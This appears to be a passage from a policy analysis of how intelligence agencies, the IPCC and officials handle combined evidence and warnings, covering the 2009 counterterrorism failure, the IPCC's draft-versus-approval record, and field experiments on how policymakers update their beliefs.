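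Perhaps the most worrying finding was about responsibility. Congress had made the Center the government's "primary organization" for integrating intelligence on terrorism, but the Center told the committee that no single body had sole responsibility for connecting separate pieces of intelligence, or for failing to connect them. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and nobody there had the job of following the rest. Chambliss and Burr replied that overlapping work by several agencies is a valuable check, but cannot replace one agency with ultimate responsibility. This is a fair answer to Posner in principle, but in 2009 the country had both overlapping analysts and a designated lead agency and still missed the plot.

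The central system may also have made another department less careful. The State Department could have revoked Abdulmutallab's visa based on what its own embassies knew, but it waited for the intelligence agencies to decide whether he belonged on a watchlist. The analysts who made that decision read the rules so strictly that they did not think they could give the embassy's recommendation extra weight. The warning threshold was too high for this case, and the State Department had in effect adopted it without asking whether it suited visa decisions.

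The committee admitted that it was judging with hindsight. Officials had told it that these reports were among thousands, and that other threats had looked more pressing. The Center's analysts also had to search several databases separately and link the results from memory. In 2010 the Center set up a group to pursue weak leads, which directly addressed one of these problems.

### What the fusion centres sent to Washington

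In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a study of the fusion centres. Its investigators read the 610 draft intelligence reports that came out of the centres between 1 April 2009 and 30 April 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. One cancelled draft described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be courteous to the police. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, only 94 had some connection with terrorism. Many of those 94 came out months late, and more than a quarter seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process.

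The Los Angeles Times reported that the investigators found nothing in the reports that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The investigators also found that the department could not say how much it had spent on the centres. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The study drew quick and angry objections, and Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) collects the main ones. The department called the study out of date and said the investigators had refused to look at relevant data. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, said the investigators had not examined the finished reports that analysts in Washington wrote from this raw material. He credited the centres with hundreds of tips and leads for FBI investigations. Police associations added that the centres belong to states and cities and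 deal with every kind of crime. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run a national scheme for reporting suspicious activity, pointed to some 25,000 vetted reports in the previous year.

Lieberman's objection is the best of these, because a dull raw report can become useful once somebody combines it with others. But his side did not show how often this had happened. O'Reilly's figure of 25,000 reports measures activity, and any number of those reports could have been useless. Officials had also credited the centres with helping to uncover a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009, although the FBI was already investigating the main suspect when the Colorado centre helped. The Senate study is therefore good evidence that the centres added little to federal warnings about terrorism in those 13 months, but it did not try to measure their value to local police.

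### Counting attacks that did not happen

It is hard to credit the National Counterterrorism Center with the plots that agencies stopped after it opened, or with the absence of another attack on the scale of 2001, though its supporters can point to both. During the same years, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, the government tightened its visa checks, and American forces killed or captured many of al Qaeda's leaders. Several agencies usually contribute to a successful investigation, and each can honestly claim to have helped. As with the foiled plots that Dahl studied, some of these plots might have come to nothing anyway.

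Such figures can shrink sharply under scrutiny, as another agency's did. In 2013 Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, credited two surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. Under questioning in the Senate, he accepted that only 13 had any connection with the United States. A federal oversight board with access to secret files then examined one of the programmes, which collected Americans' telephone records. The board found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

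Major attacks are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether the reforms worked. Suppose a country would suffer one every eight years on average, and a new centre halves that rate. The chance of going 20 years without an attack rises from about 8% to about 29%. The centre would be saving many lives, but the country would still probably suffer at least one attack, which critics would cite as proof that the reform had failed. If 20 years did pass without an attack, that could also be due to luck.

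Near misses such as the 2009 plot are more informative because investigators can see which reports the analysts had and what they did with them. But studying near misses reveals nothing about the cases that analysts got right. The Center could learn more about its sensitivity by planting traces of invented plots among real reports and measuring how often its analysts found them.

### The Director's office in 2026

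The Director's office had grown to about 2,000 people by early 2025, and members of both parties thought it could be smaller. In August 2025 the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut its workforce by nearly 50%, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* gives a target of about 1,300 people, a cut of roughly a third. The plan also moved the main work of the centres on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats into other parts of the office. Supporters of the cuts argue, much as Posner had predicted, that an office meant to help the agencies work together has become another layer of bureaucracy. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff.

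More cuts followed in June 2026, when President Donald Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, the acting director. Pulte had no national security experience. The 2004 Act requires such experience only of the president's nominees for the post, and an acting director needs no nomination. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that the office shrank to little more than half its earlier size.

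The National Intelligence Council fared much worse than the National Counterterrorism Center. In June, *Trump administration conducting mass firings at top US intelligence agency* (Lyn, 2026) relayed a report that Pulte wanted staff to identify 400 people to fire from the center, but officials later said that the cuts had not affected it significantly. At the council, about 20 people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, and the top official went on administrative leave. Congress had written both bodies into the 2004 Act, but that did not protect the council's staff.

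The council's trouble had begun more than a year earlier, in the spring of 2025, when it judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua. The administration had asserted the opposite to justify deportations. That May, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and outsiders cannot be sure of her motive. But the removals gave analysts a new reason to soften unwelcome judgements, and a reader of the finished estimate would be unable to tell if they had.

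The office is also easy to shrink because much of its workforce is on loan from the CIA and other agencies. Borrowed officers are useful to a body that combines evidence, because they know what information their own agencies have and how far to trust it. But a director can send them back to their agencies without firing anyone or asking Congress. Of the first 51 people Pulte removed, 45 were sent back.

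Jay Clayton, whom the Senate later confirmed as Director and who also leads Trump's AI task force, has started to reverse some of these staff cuts. In November, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), relaying NBC News, reported that he was asking some of the people who had left to return, though the next director could remove them again.

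## What the IPCC's drafts and past projections show

Intelligence estimates usually stay secret for decades, so outsiders can seldom compare a draft with the final text. The IPCC's work is easier to check. Researchers have compared the summaries its scientists drafted with the ones governments approved, and its oldest projections date from 1990, so some can now be compared with what happened. These comparisons help test two predictions from theory: that a text loses strength when many parties must approve it, and that an overcautious body underestimates dangers more often than it exaggerates them.

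### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC's governing body, the panel, consists of its 195 member governments, which commission a full assessment every five to eight years. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, stress that governments take part from the beginning. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on the chapters and topics.
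2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, which the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors review published research in three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.
4. The authors draft a summary for policymakers, governments send written comments on it, and the authors revise it.
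5. Delegates and authors meet for several days and go through the summary sentence by sentence until no government objects.

In this last step, governments approve the text line by line. A single government can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report.

IPCC (2024), a factsheet on the procedure, distinguishes governments' "approval" of the summary from their "acceptance" of the full report. When governments accept a report, they agree that it is a comprehensive and balanced account, without debating each line. Scientists therefore control the full text, although governments have already approved its outline and commented on a draft, and the authors may later adjust the text to match the approved summary.

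The summary matters so much because the full report is so long. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) puts the sixth assessment at about 8,000 pages. Its 782 authors drew on 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (2025).

The authors also have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, combines the strength of the evidence with how much experts agree. The scheme resembles Sherman Kent's table of odds for intelligence estimates. The approved summary keeps the IPCC's terms, so a minister who reads only the summary still sees how sure the authors are. The terms are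 easy to misread, though. A "likely" range for sea-level rise leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure will fall outside it.

### What changed between draft and approval

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%, whereas they would have shrunk if governments mainly blocked sentences.

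For one of them, the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, the team classified all 886 changes by purpose. Its authors had made two-thirds of the changes before the approval meeting, in response to written comments, and most of those improved clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. The 288 changes made at the meeting more often added examples, made a finding more relevant to policy, or shifted its emphasis or balance. These 288 changes produced nearly half of the extra length.

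Passages on politically sensitive findings often grew the most. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the passage on observed warming grew by 64%. The passage on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998, which newspapers had covered, grew from 54 words to 128. In six of the eight summaries, revisions removed fewer than 20 words for every 100 they added.

The carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level, met more resistance. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary to be approved. The authors had heard that there would be opposition and had taken care over the support for each sentence in the underlying chapter. The passage stayed in the summary and, by Mach and colleagues'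 count, nearly doubled in length.

This evidence counts against the view that governments simply delete alarming findings. But a longer passage isn't necessarily a stronger one, and Mach and colleagues did not score whether the warnings became weaker. They also had a stake in the answer, since Chris Field, one of the four, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they studied most closely. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". More fundamentally, the comparison starts with the draft that governments received, so it would miss anything the summary's writers had already left out because they expected a fight.

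### The deletions of 2014

The clearest losses came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation. The summary lost three figures and ten panels of figures, all showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

*Politics of approval*, a study of how delegates and authors influence such sessions, says the struggle over how to categorise countries peaked at the Berlin meeting. Emissions had recently grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the existing climate treaty separated developed countries, which had special duties, from all others. A chart by income group would have made that division look out of date.

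Robert Stavins, an economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the working group's chairs soon afterwards. He wrote that delegates in his session would only approve text that made no government uncomfortable, and that the result should be called a "summary by policymakers". Navroz Dubash and other authors argued instead in the journal *Science* that authors should work through the political readings of their material with governments rather than try to insulate the text from politics.

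One comparison gives Dubash's side some support. The fifth assessment's final synthesis lost a box on the treaty's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. A similar box in the impacts summary had survived approval after long discussion, and came out a third longer. So the chairing and mood of a meeting seem to matter as well as the topic.

Anyone could still look up the deleted figures in the full report. The American public had less protection in 2002, when it could read only a shortened version of the Iraq estimate. But many readers stop at the summary, and the full report doesn't help them. The material cut from the summary in 2014 was mostly about who was responsible for emissions and what countries had agreed to do about them. Approval did less to weaken the statements about how dangerous climate change is. Governments appear to find it easier to agree on a shared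 danger than on anything that implies who should pay.

### Erring on the side of least drama

A summary can also be too cautious because the scientists themselves were too cautious. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", meaning they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. If this is right, abolishing line-by-line approval would not remove this caution, because it is there before any delegate sees the text.

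Their evidence begins with published comparisons of projections and outcomes. The third assessment, in 2001, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models had simulated. No projection in the fourth assessment or earlier included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Warming was within the projected range, towards the top. At least one projection of warming, in the first assessment in 1990, was too high.

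To explain the pattern, the team interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and the Antarctic ice. In February 1992 NASA had warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did appear in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than what they published.

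Scientists who remember that episode have good reason to fear false alarms more than misses, as the theory of blame predicts for an office before any disaster has happened. But the evidence that this fear distorted the IPCC's projections is weaker. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that two of their main comparisons use much of the same data, so the two are not independent. The periods compared were also short. And an underestimate can result from missing evidence rather than excessive restraint, if nobody yet understood a process well enough to model it.

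The temperature record is the best evidence against a strong general bias towards calm among climate scientists. Such a bias should have led them to underestimate warming, and by and large they did not. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. Several of the others were wrong mainly because of poor guesses about future emissions, and once the team allowed for that, 14 of the 17 matched. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, similarly says in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

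Some critics think the IPCC's reports are too alarming because they assume emissions that are too high. The fifth assessment's highest scenario, RCP8.5, came to mean "business as usual" in much later research. Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that reaching it would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which may be more coal than anyone can mine. Emissions had been following the high-end scenarios in the years before 2009, so modellers had reason to choose RCP8.5 at the time. But studies went on presenting this worst case as the expected one after growth in coal use had slowed. The full report of the sixth assessment acknowledged that such high emissions had become unlikely.

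### Sea level across three assessments

Sea-level rise shows the problem of caution most clearly, because one poorly understood part of it could be very large. Most of the rise so far has come from water expanding as it warms and from glaciers and ice sheets melting, and scientists can calculate both fairly well. The main uncertainty is whether ice sheets will slide into the sea faster. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia.

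In the years before the fourth assessment, satellites and aircraft showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models said they should. According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had four options:

- They could use the models anyway and explain their flaws.
- They could present several rough estimates from simpler methods, though this work was new and mostly not yet peer reviewed.
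- They could describe their figures as a probable minimum.
- They could calculate the parts they understood and assume that the ice would go on flowing at about its current rate.

They took the last option. The 2007 summary gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century across all scenarios, with a warning that faster ice flow could add to it. The range was quoted more widely than the warning. Its upper end was also lower than the 0.88 metres in the 2001 assessment, so a hurried reader could have concluded that the danger had diminished at a time when the ice was speeding up.

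Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus*, also published in *Science* that year. They argued that agreement had been valuable in the IPCC's early days, when governments needed to know that the basic science was sound. By 2007 that was settled, and governments had a greater need for a full account of the uncertainty, including the extreme possibilities that a consensus tends to leave out. They wanted the IPCC to report where the models themselves might be wrong and to make more use of other evidence, such as past climates and the separate judgements of individual experts. Kent's footnotes were meant to answer the same complaint, but IPCC authors cannot record their dissent in footnotes.

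Some of the 2007 report's authors have defended the choice as the best judgement available at the time. They had a point, since making up a number for a process nobody could model would have invited the treatment NASA got. But the third option needed no new number. The report could have called 0.59 metres a probable minimum for the highest scenario, or left the top of the range open, so that planners could see what was known and what wasn't.

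The next two assessments gradually added the ice back into their projections. The table gives the range for each assessment's highest-emission scenario. The starting dates differ slightly, but this changes the comparison by only a few centimetres.

| Assessment | Projected rise by about 2100 | Rapid loss from ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 0.26–0.59 m | Outside the range, with a warning in the text |
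| Fifth (2013) | 0.52–0.98 m | Partly included; a collapse in Antarctica might add several tenths of a metre |
| Sixth (2021) | 0.63–1.01 m | Partly included; a separate extreme case approaches 2 m |

The sixth assessment's extreme case for sea level rise is what the IPCC calls a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome. The approved summary states that with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 (low confidence) "cannot be ruled out". Governments reviewed and approved that sentence, so line-by-line approval does not always remove frightening findings.

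This approach reports a poorly understood danger much better than the 2007 range did. A town deciding where to put a car park can use the likely range, while the designers of a nuclear power station or a storm barrier can plan for the extreme case. However, the 2-metre figure assumes both rapid ice loss and the emissions scenario that the same assessment described as unlikely. Readers who quote it without those conditions overstate the risk.

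The figure for the extreme case also came late, fourteen years after the summary that left out rapid ice loss. Part of that time was needed for research, which no committee could have skipped. But individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres of sea-level rise soon after the 2007 report, and a government that relied on the IPCC alone had to wait two more assessments to see a comparable figure in a summary.

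In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's second assessment, from 1996, with 30 years of measurements. The middle projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres, and the sea had risen by about 9. The projection was close even though the assessment underestimated how much the ice sheets would contribute. The IPCC's sea-level projections have been good enough for ordinary planning over a few decades, but they are weaker on unlikely, extreme rises, which matter most for a warning of catastrophe.

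### The Himalayan glaciers and the review of 2010

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was a false alarm. The fourth assessment's full report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. The date had no scientific basis. It came from a campaign group's report, and originally from a magazine article. The glaciers were too thick to melt in under 30 years. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

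The claim appeared in a regional chapter, never in the summary for policymakers. Scientists control the chapters, and government delegates do not argue over each sentence in them. People who would like to take governments out of the process should allow for the fact that scientific control did not guarantee accuracy here, though the case does not show that delegates would have caught the error.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. It also found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The IPCC therefore already had the evidence it needed to prevent this false alarm.

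The committee wanted stronger editors who would make sure authors answered reviewers, a policy on conflicts of interest, and an executive committee that could respond quickly to problems. It criticised the working group on impacts for attaching "high confidence" to statements so vague that almost nothing could disprove them. McClelland made a similar complaint about "could" in intelligence estimates. The committee also recommended that governments send more of their objections to the summaries in writing before the approval meeting. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and new guidance on its uncertainty terms. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* also links the changes to "Climategate", the 2009 theft of climate scientists' emails, which sceptics had used to attack the IPCC's credibility.

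### Ownership and its limits

Defenders of line-by-line approval accept that it has drawbacks, but argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. A government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dispute the science later. *Governmental Approval*, by De Pryck, describes this endorsement as a key part of the IPCC's perceived success. Buck and colleagues note that delegates at UN climate negotiations, which also work by consensus, do not usually question the approved findings. This is valuable because any oil exporter could otherwise take up negotiating time by disputing whether the planet is warming. Government endorsement is also the part of the IPCC model that designers of panels on antimicrobial resistance and AI most want to copy.

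The reports have reached governments at important moments. The first assessment was the starting point for negotiating the 1992 climate convention, and *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* credits later ones with underpinning the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, the IPCC's findings contributed to the Paris commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them. Nobody can show how much of this depended on governments having approved the text. Most of the testimony that approval gives governments a sense of ownership over the findings comes from people who took part in the process.

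Governments' ownership of an IPCC report does not guarantee that they will accept its implications. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which climate negotiators had requested. Two months later, at the climate summit in Poland, four of those governments, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, prevented the conference from formally recognising the report. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* explains that they feared their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal.

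A delegation's agreement to a report also doesn't mean that the rest of its government has understood it. The sixth assessment found that global emissions had to peak before 2025 for the world to have a good chance of limiting warming to about 1.5°C. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports surveys in which members of the British parliament thought emissions could peak later. According to the paper, surprisingly little research exists on whether parliamentarians take in the IPCC's main messages.

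Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, which compiles national figures. It would be unfair to blame the IPCC for all of that rise. Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone, so a government can believe the IPCC's reports and still do little. Governments have made some response. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels probably deserve more of the credit for this than any IPCC summary does. Of the four steps that a warning has to pass, the IPCC has done well at being received and fairly well at being believed. Its influence on the later steps is hard to separate from everything else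 that affects energy policy.

### Stuck over the seventh assessment

Governments can also filter a warning by deciding when it is published. Since January 2024 they have failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the second one finishes in November 2028. The scientists leading the assessment proposed finishing all three main reports by that September. Robert Vautard, one of those scientists, told Reuters that approving such a schedule normally takes "a matter of minutes".

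India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time. European, Latin American and small island states are among those that want the reports before the stocktake. By October 2026 the panel had narrowed the choice to four timetables, set out in Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The last of the three reports would appear in September 2028, before the stocktake, under the scientists' preferred option, and in July 2029, after the stocktake, under the slowest.

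There are legitimate reasons for delay. Scientists in poorer countries do unpaid IPCC work on top of their jobs and publish less of the research that the IPCC assesses. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very fast process would not be inclusive. An assessment that relies mainly on research from rich countries may also share those countries' blind spots, because combining studies doesn't average out errors they have in common. But several of the loudest supporters of delay export oil, and Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, thinks that some countries are stalling. Support for delay may come from both concern about inclusion and a wish to stall, and an outsider can't tell from the arguments alone which matters more.

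The United States stayed out of the dispute but damaged the IPCC by withdrawing from it. The administration reportedly withdrew American officials and federal scientists from an IPCC meeting in February 2025, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. In January 2026 the United States, which had been the biggest funder, left the organisation altogether. American universities still nominate authors, so the country's scientists are still taking part, but no American delegate will have agreed to the wording of the next summary.

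The panel's meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a timetable or a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that it left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis". It also reports that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on dates before the end of the year. In November the climate summit in Turkey was preparing to back the IPCC's scientific authority and ask for clarity about its schedule, according to Infobae's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026).

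At a virtual session in early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, after Skea's deadline. The IPCC stressed in a press release that work could continue. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Vautard called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. If the later reports miss the stocktake, negotiators will have to judge progress on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change from assessments the IPCC published in 2022.

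## Experiments on how officials use combined evidence

The IPCC's history cannot show what governments would have done without its reports. Researchers can answer a narrower version of that question by giving evidence to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not receive it. Economists have run several such experiments on officials, mostly about routine policies such as tax collection.

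### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The larger one took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter summarised several trials and the mayors got a short printed summary, so the session was a small evidence synthesis on one cheap policy. In one of the trials, from Peru, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

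About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the comparison group, 32% used some form of reminder, and a mayor's attendance raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Tax officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information had apparently spread beyond the mayor's office.

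This is probably the best evidence that telling officials about research can change what a government does, but the estimate is imprecise: the true effect of attending could be anywhere from close to zero to 20 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points among all those invited. The researchers also could not rule out that a recommendation from the same trusted organisation, with no evidence attached, would have worked just as well.

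The smaller experiment looked at beliefs. In it, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. They could then spend lottery tickets, each with a chance of winning a trip to the United States, to see the result of a real study. Each official named the most tickets they would give up, and a computer drew a number at random. If that number was no higher than their own, they gave up that many tickets and saw the result, so they had no reason to understate their interest. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage.

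The researchers then measured how far the result moved each official, using a standard formula:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × the study's result

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its answer, and it averaged about one third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read a study that found 0.1 would typically have moved to 0.3. About 28% did not seem to change their estimates, though some may have made changes too small for the tablet to record.

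Officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was too small. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so under the researchers' assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their own prior estimates. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. If officials treat joint assessments the same way, a review of several hundred papers may move them only a little more than a single paper would.

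### City governments that left good results unused

Evidence had less influence in American cities. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities had tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials, although the changes cost very little and lawyers and politicians had already cleared them. The cities' own staff had also designed the trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services.

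The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the versions that had done worse than the alternative and 30% of those that had clearly done better. They adopted 38% of the versions with effects in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials this gap could be chance.

By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the letter or email before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial had introduced a new communication, the city adopted it in 6 of 52. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia, since rewording an existing letter is easy, whereas a new one needs staff and a place in the routine.

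Years later, 14 of the 15 city contacts who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly, so forgetting alone does not explain why cities did not act on them. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, they ranked priority from their leaders high and stronger evidence near the bottom. City staff received and understood the evidence but often did not act on it. On average, the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had.

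The Brazilian results may fit this pattern. When DellaVigna's team reanalysed them, the evidence seemed to have persuaded a larger share of the municipalities that already sent taxpayers some communication than of the others, though another model could also explain the data. By the same logic, a government that already inspects AI developers could add a test to its inspections soon after reading a warning, while one without inspectors would have to create an office first.

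### Uncertainty and the size of an effect

Officials also have to judge how certain the evidence is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops those banks ran. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, then did so again after seeing hypothetical new results. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the research.

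Respondents changed their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also gave too little weight to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is, although this finding was noisier and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. In a simulation by Vivalt and Coville, someone with both habits who read six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points instead of 4.1, and would think the plausible range was 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

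Hjort's team looked for the same bias towards good news among Brazilian officials and did not find it. Such a bias would make warnings harder to believe, because a warning is usually bad news about something that officials hoped would go well. Vivalt and Coville's respondents did not neglect uncertainty entirely. When dividing up real money, they gave about 8 percentage points less to the programme and about 6 points more to further research if the confidence intervals were wide. They also responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of intervals, a change that the writers of a summary could easily make.

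Officials also find it hard to judge the scale of an effect. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal employees the most they would spend on each of six hypothetical programmes. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed final outcomes or only intermediate ones. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, 191 employees from 22 agencies took part.

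Their valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so a 1% increase in a programme's impact raised its value to them by about 0.33%. This means officials would pay only about twice as much for a programme with ten times the impact. Two simple aids raised the elasticity. It rose to 0.59 when officials saw two programmes side by side, which made ten times the impact worth nearly four times as much to them. It rose to 0.53 when they had a calculator that worked out the annual cost per person using only numbers they already had.

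Some of the insensitivity may reflect what officials care about, since a programme can be worth launching for reasons other than its size. But the aids changed the answers without adding facts, so some of it must come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. If an assessment describes each AI risk in a separate chapter, ministers may therefore treat a risk to thousands of people much like a risk to millions. A table that compares the risks on one scale would probably help, if the numbers are good enough.

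*Learning about Cumulative Learning*, an experiment with policy practitioners by Nellis, Dunning and colleagues, comes closest to testing a synthesis. It used a coordinated set of studies on whether giving citizens more information before an election changes how they vote. Vivalt and Coville describe it as comparing the effect of presenting a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically, with that of presenting individual results. They count it among the approaches that have had some success in improving how people update their beliefs. That is encouraging for central bodies, but the election studies were designed to measure the same thing, whereas an AI assessment has to combine laboratory tests, incidents and expert opinion.

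### Telling people that scientists agree

Readers of a joint assessment also learn that the experts agree, and psychologists have tested the effects of that message many times. Under the "gateway belief" model, people who learn that scientists agree on climate change should become more convinced that it is real, then more worried, and then more willing to support policies against it.

Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The standard message, that nearly all climate scientists think humans are causing climate change, shifted people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It shifted their own beliefs about climate change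 by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and it did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, was no more effective.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), a meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, found similar results across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. On average, telling people about the scientific consensus raised their perception of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the facts by 0.12.

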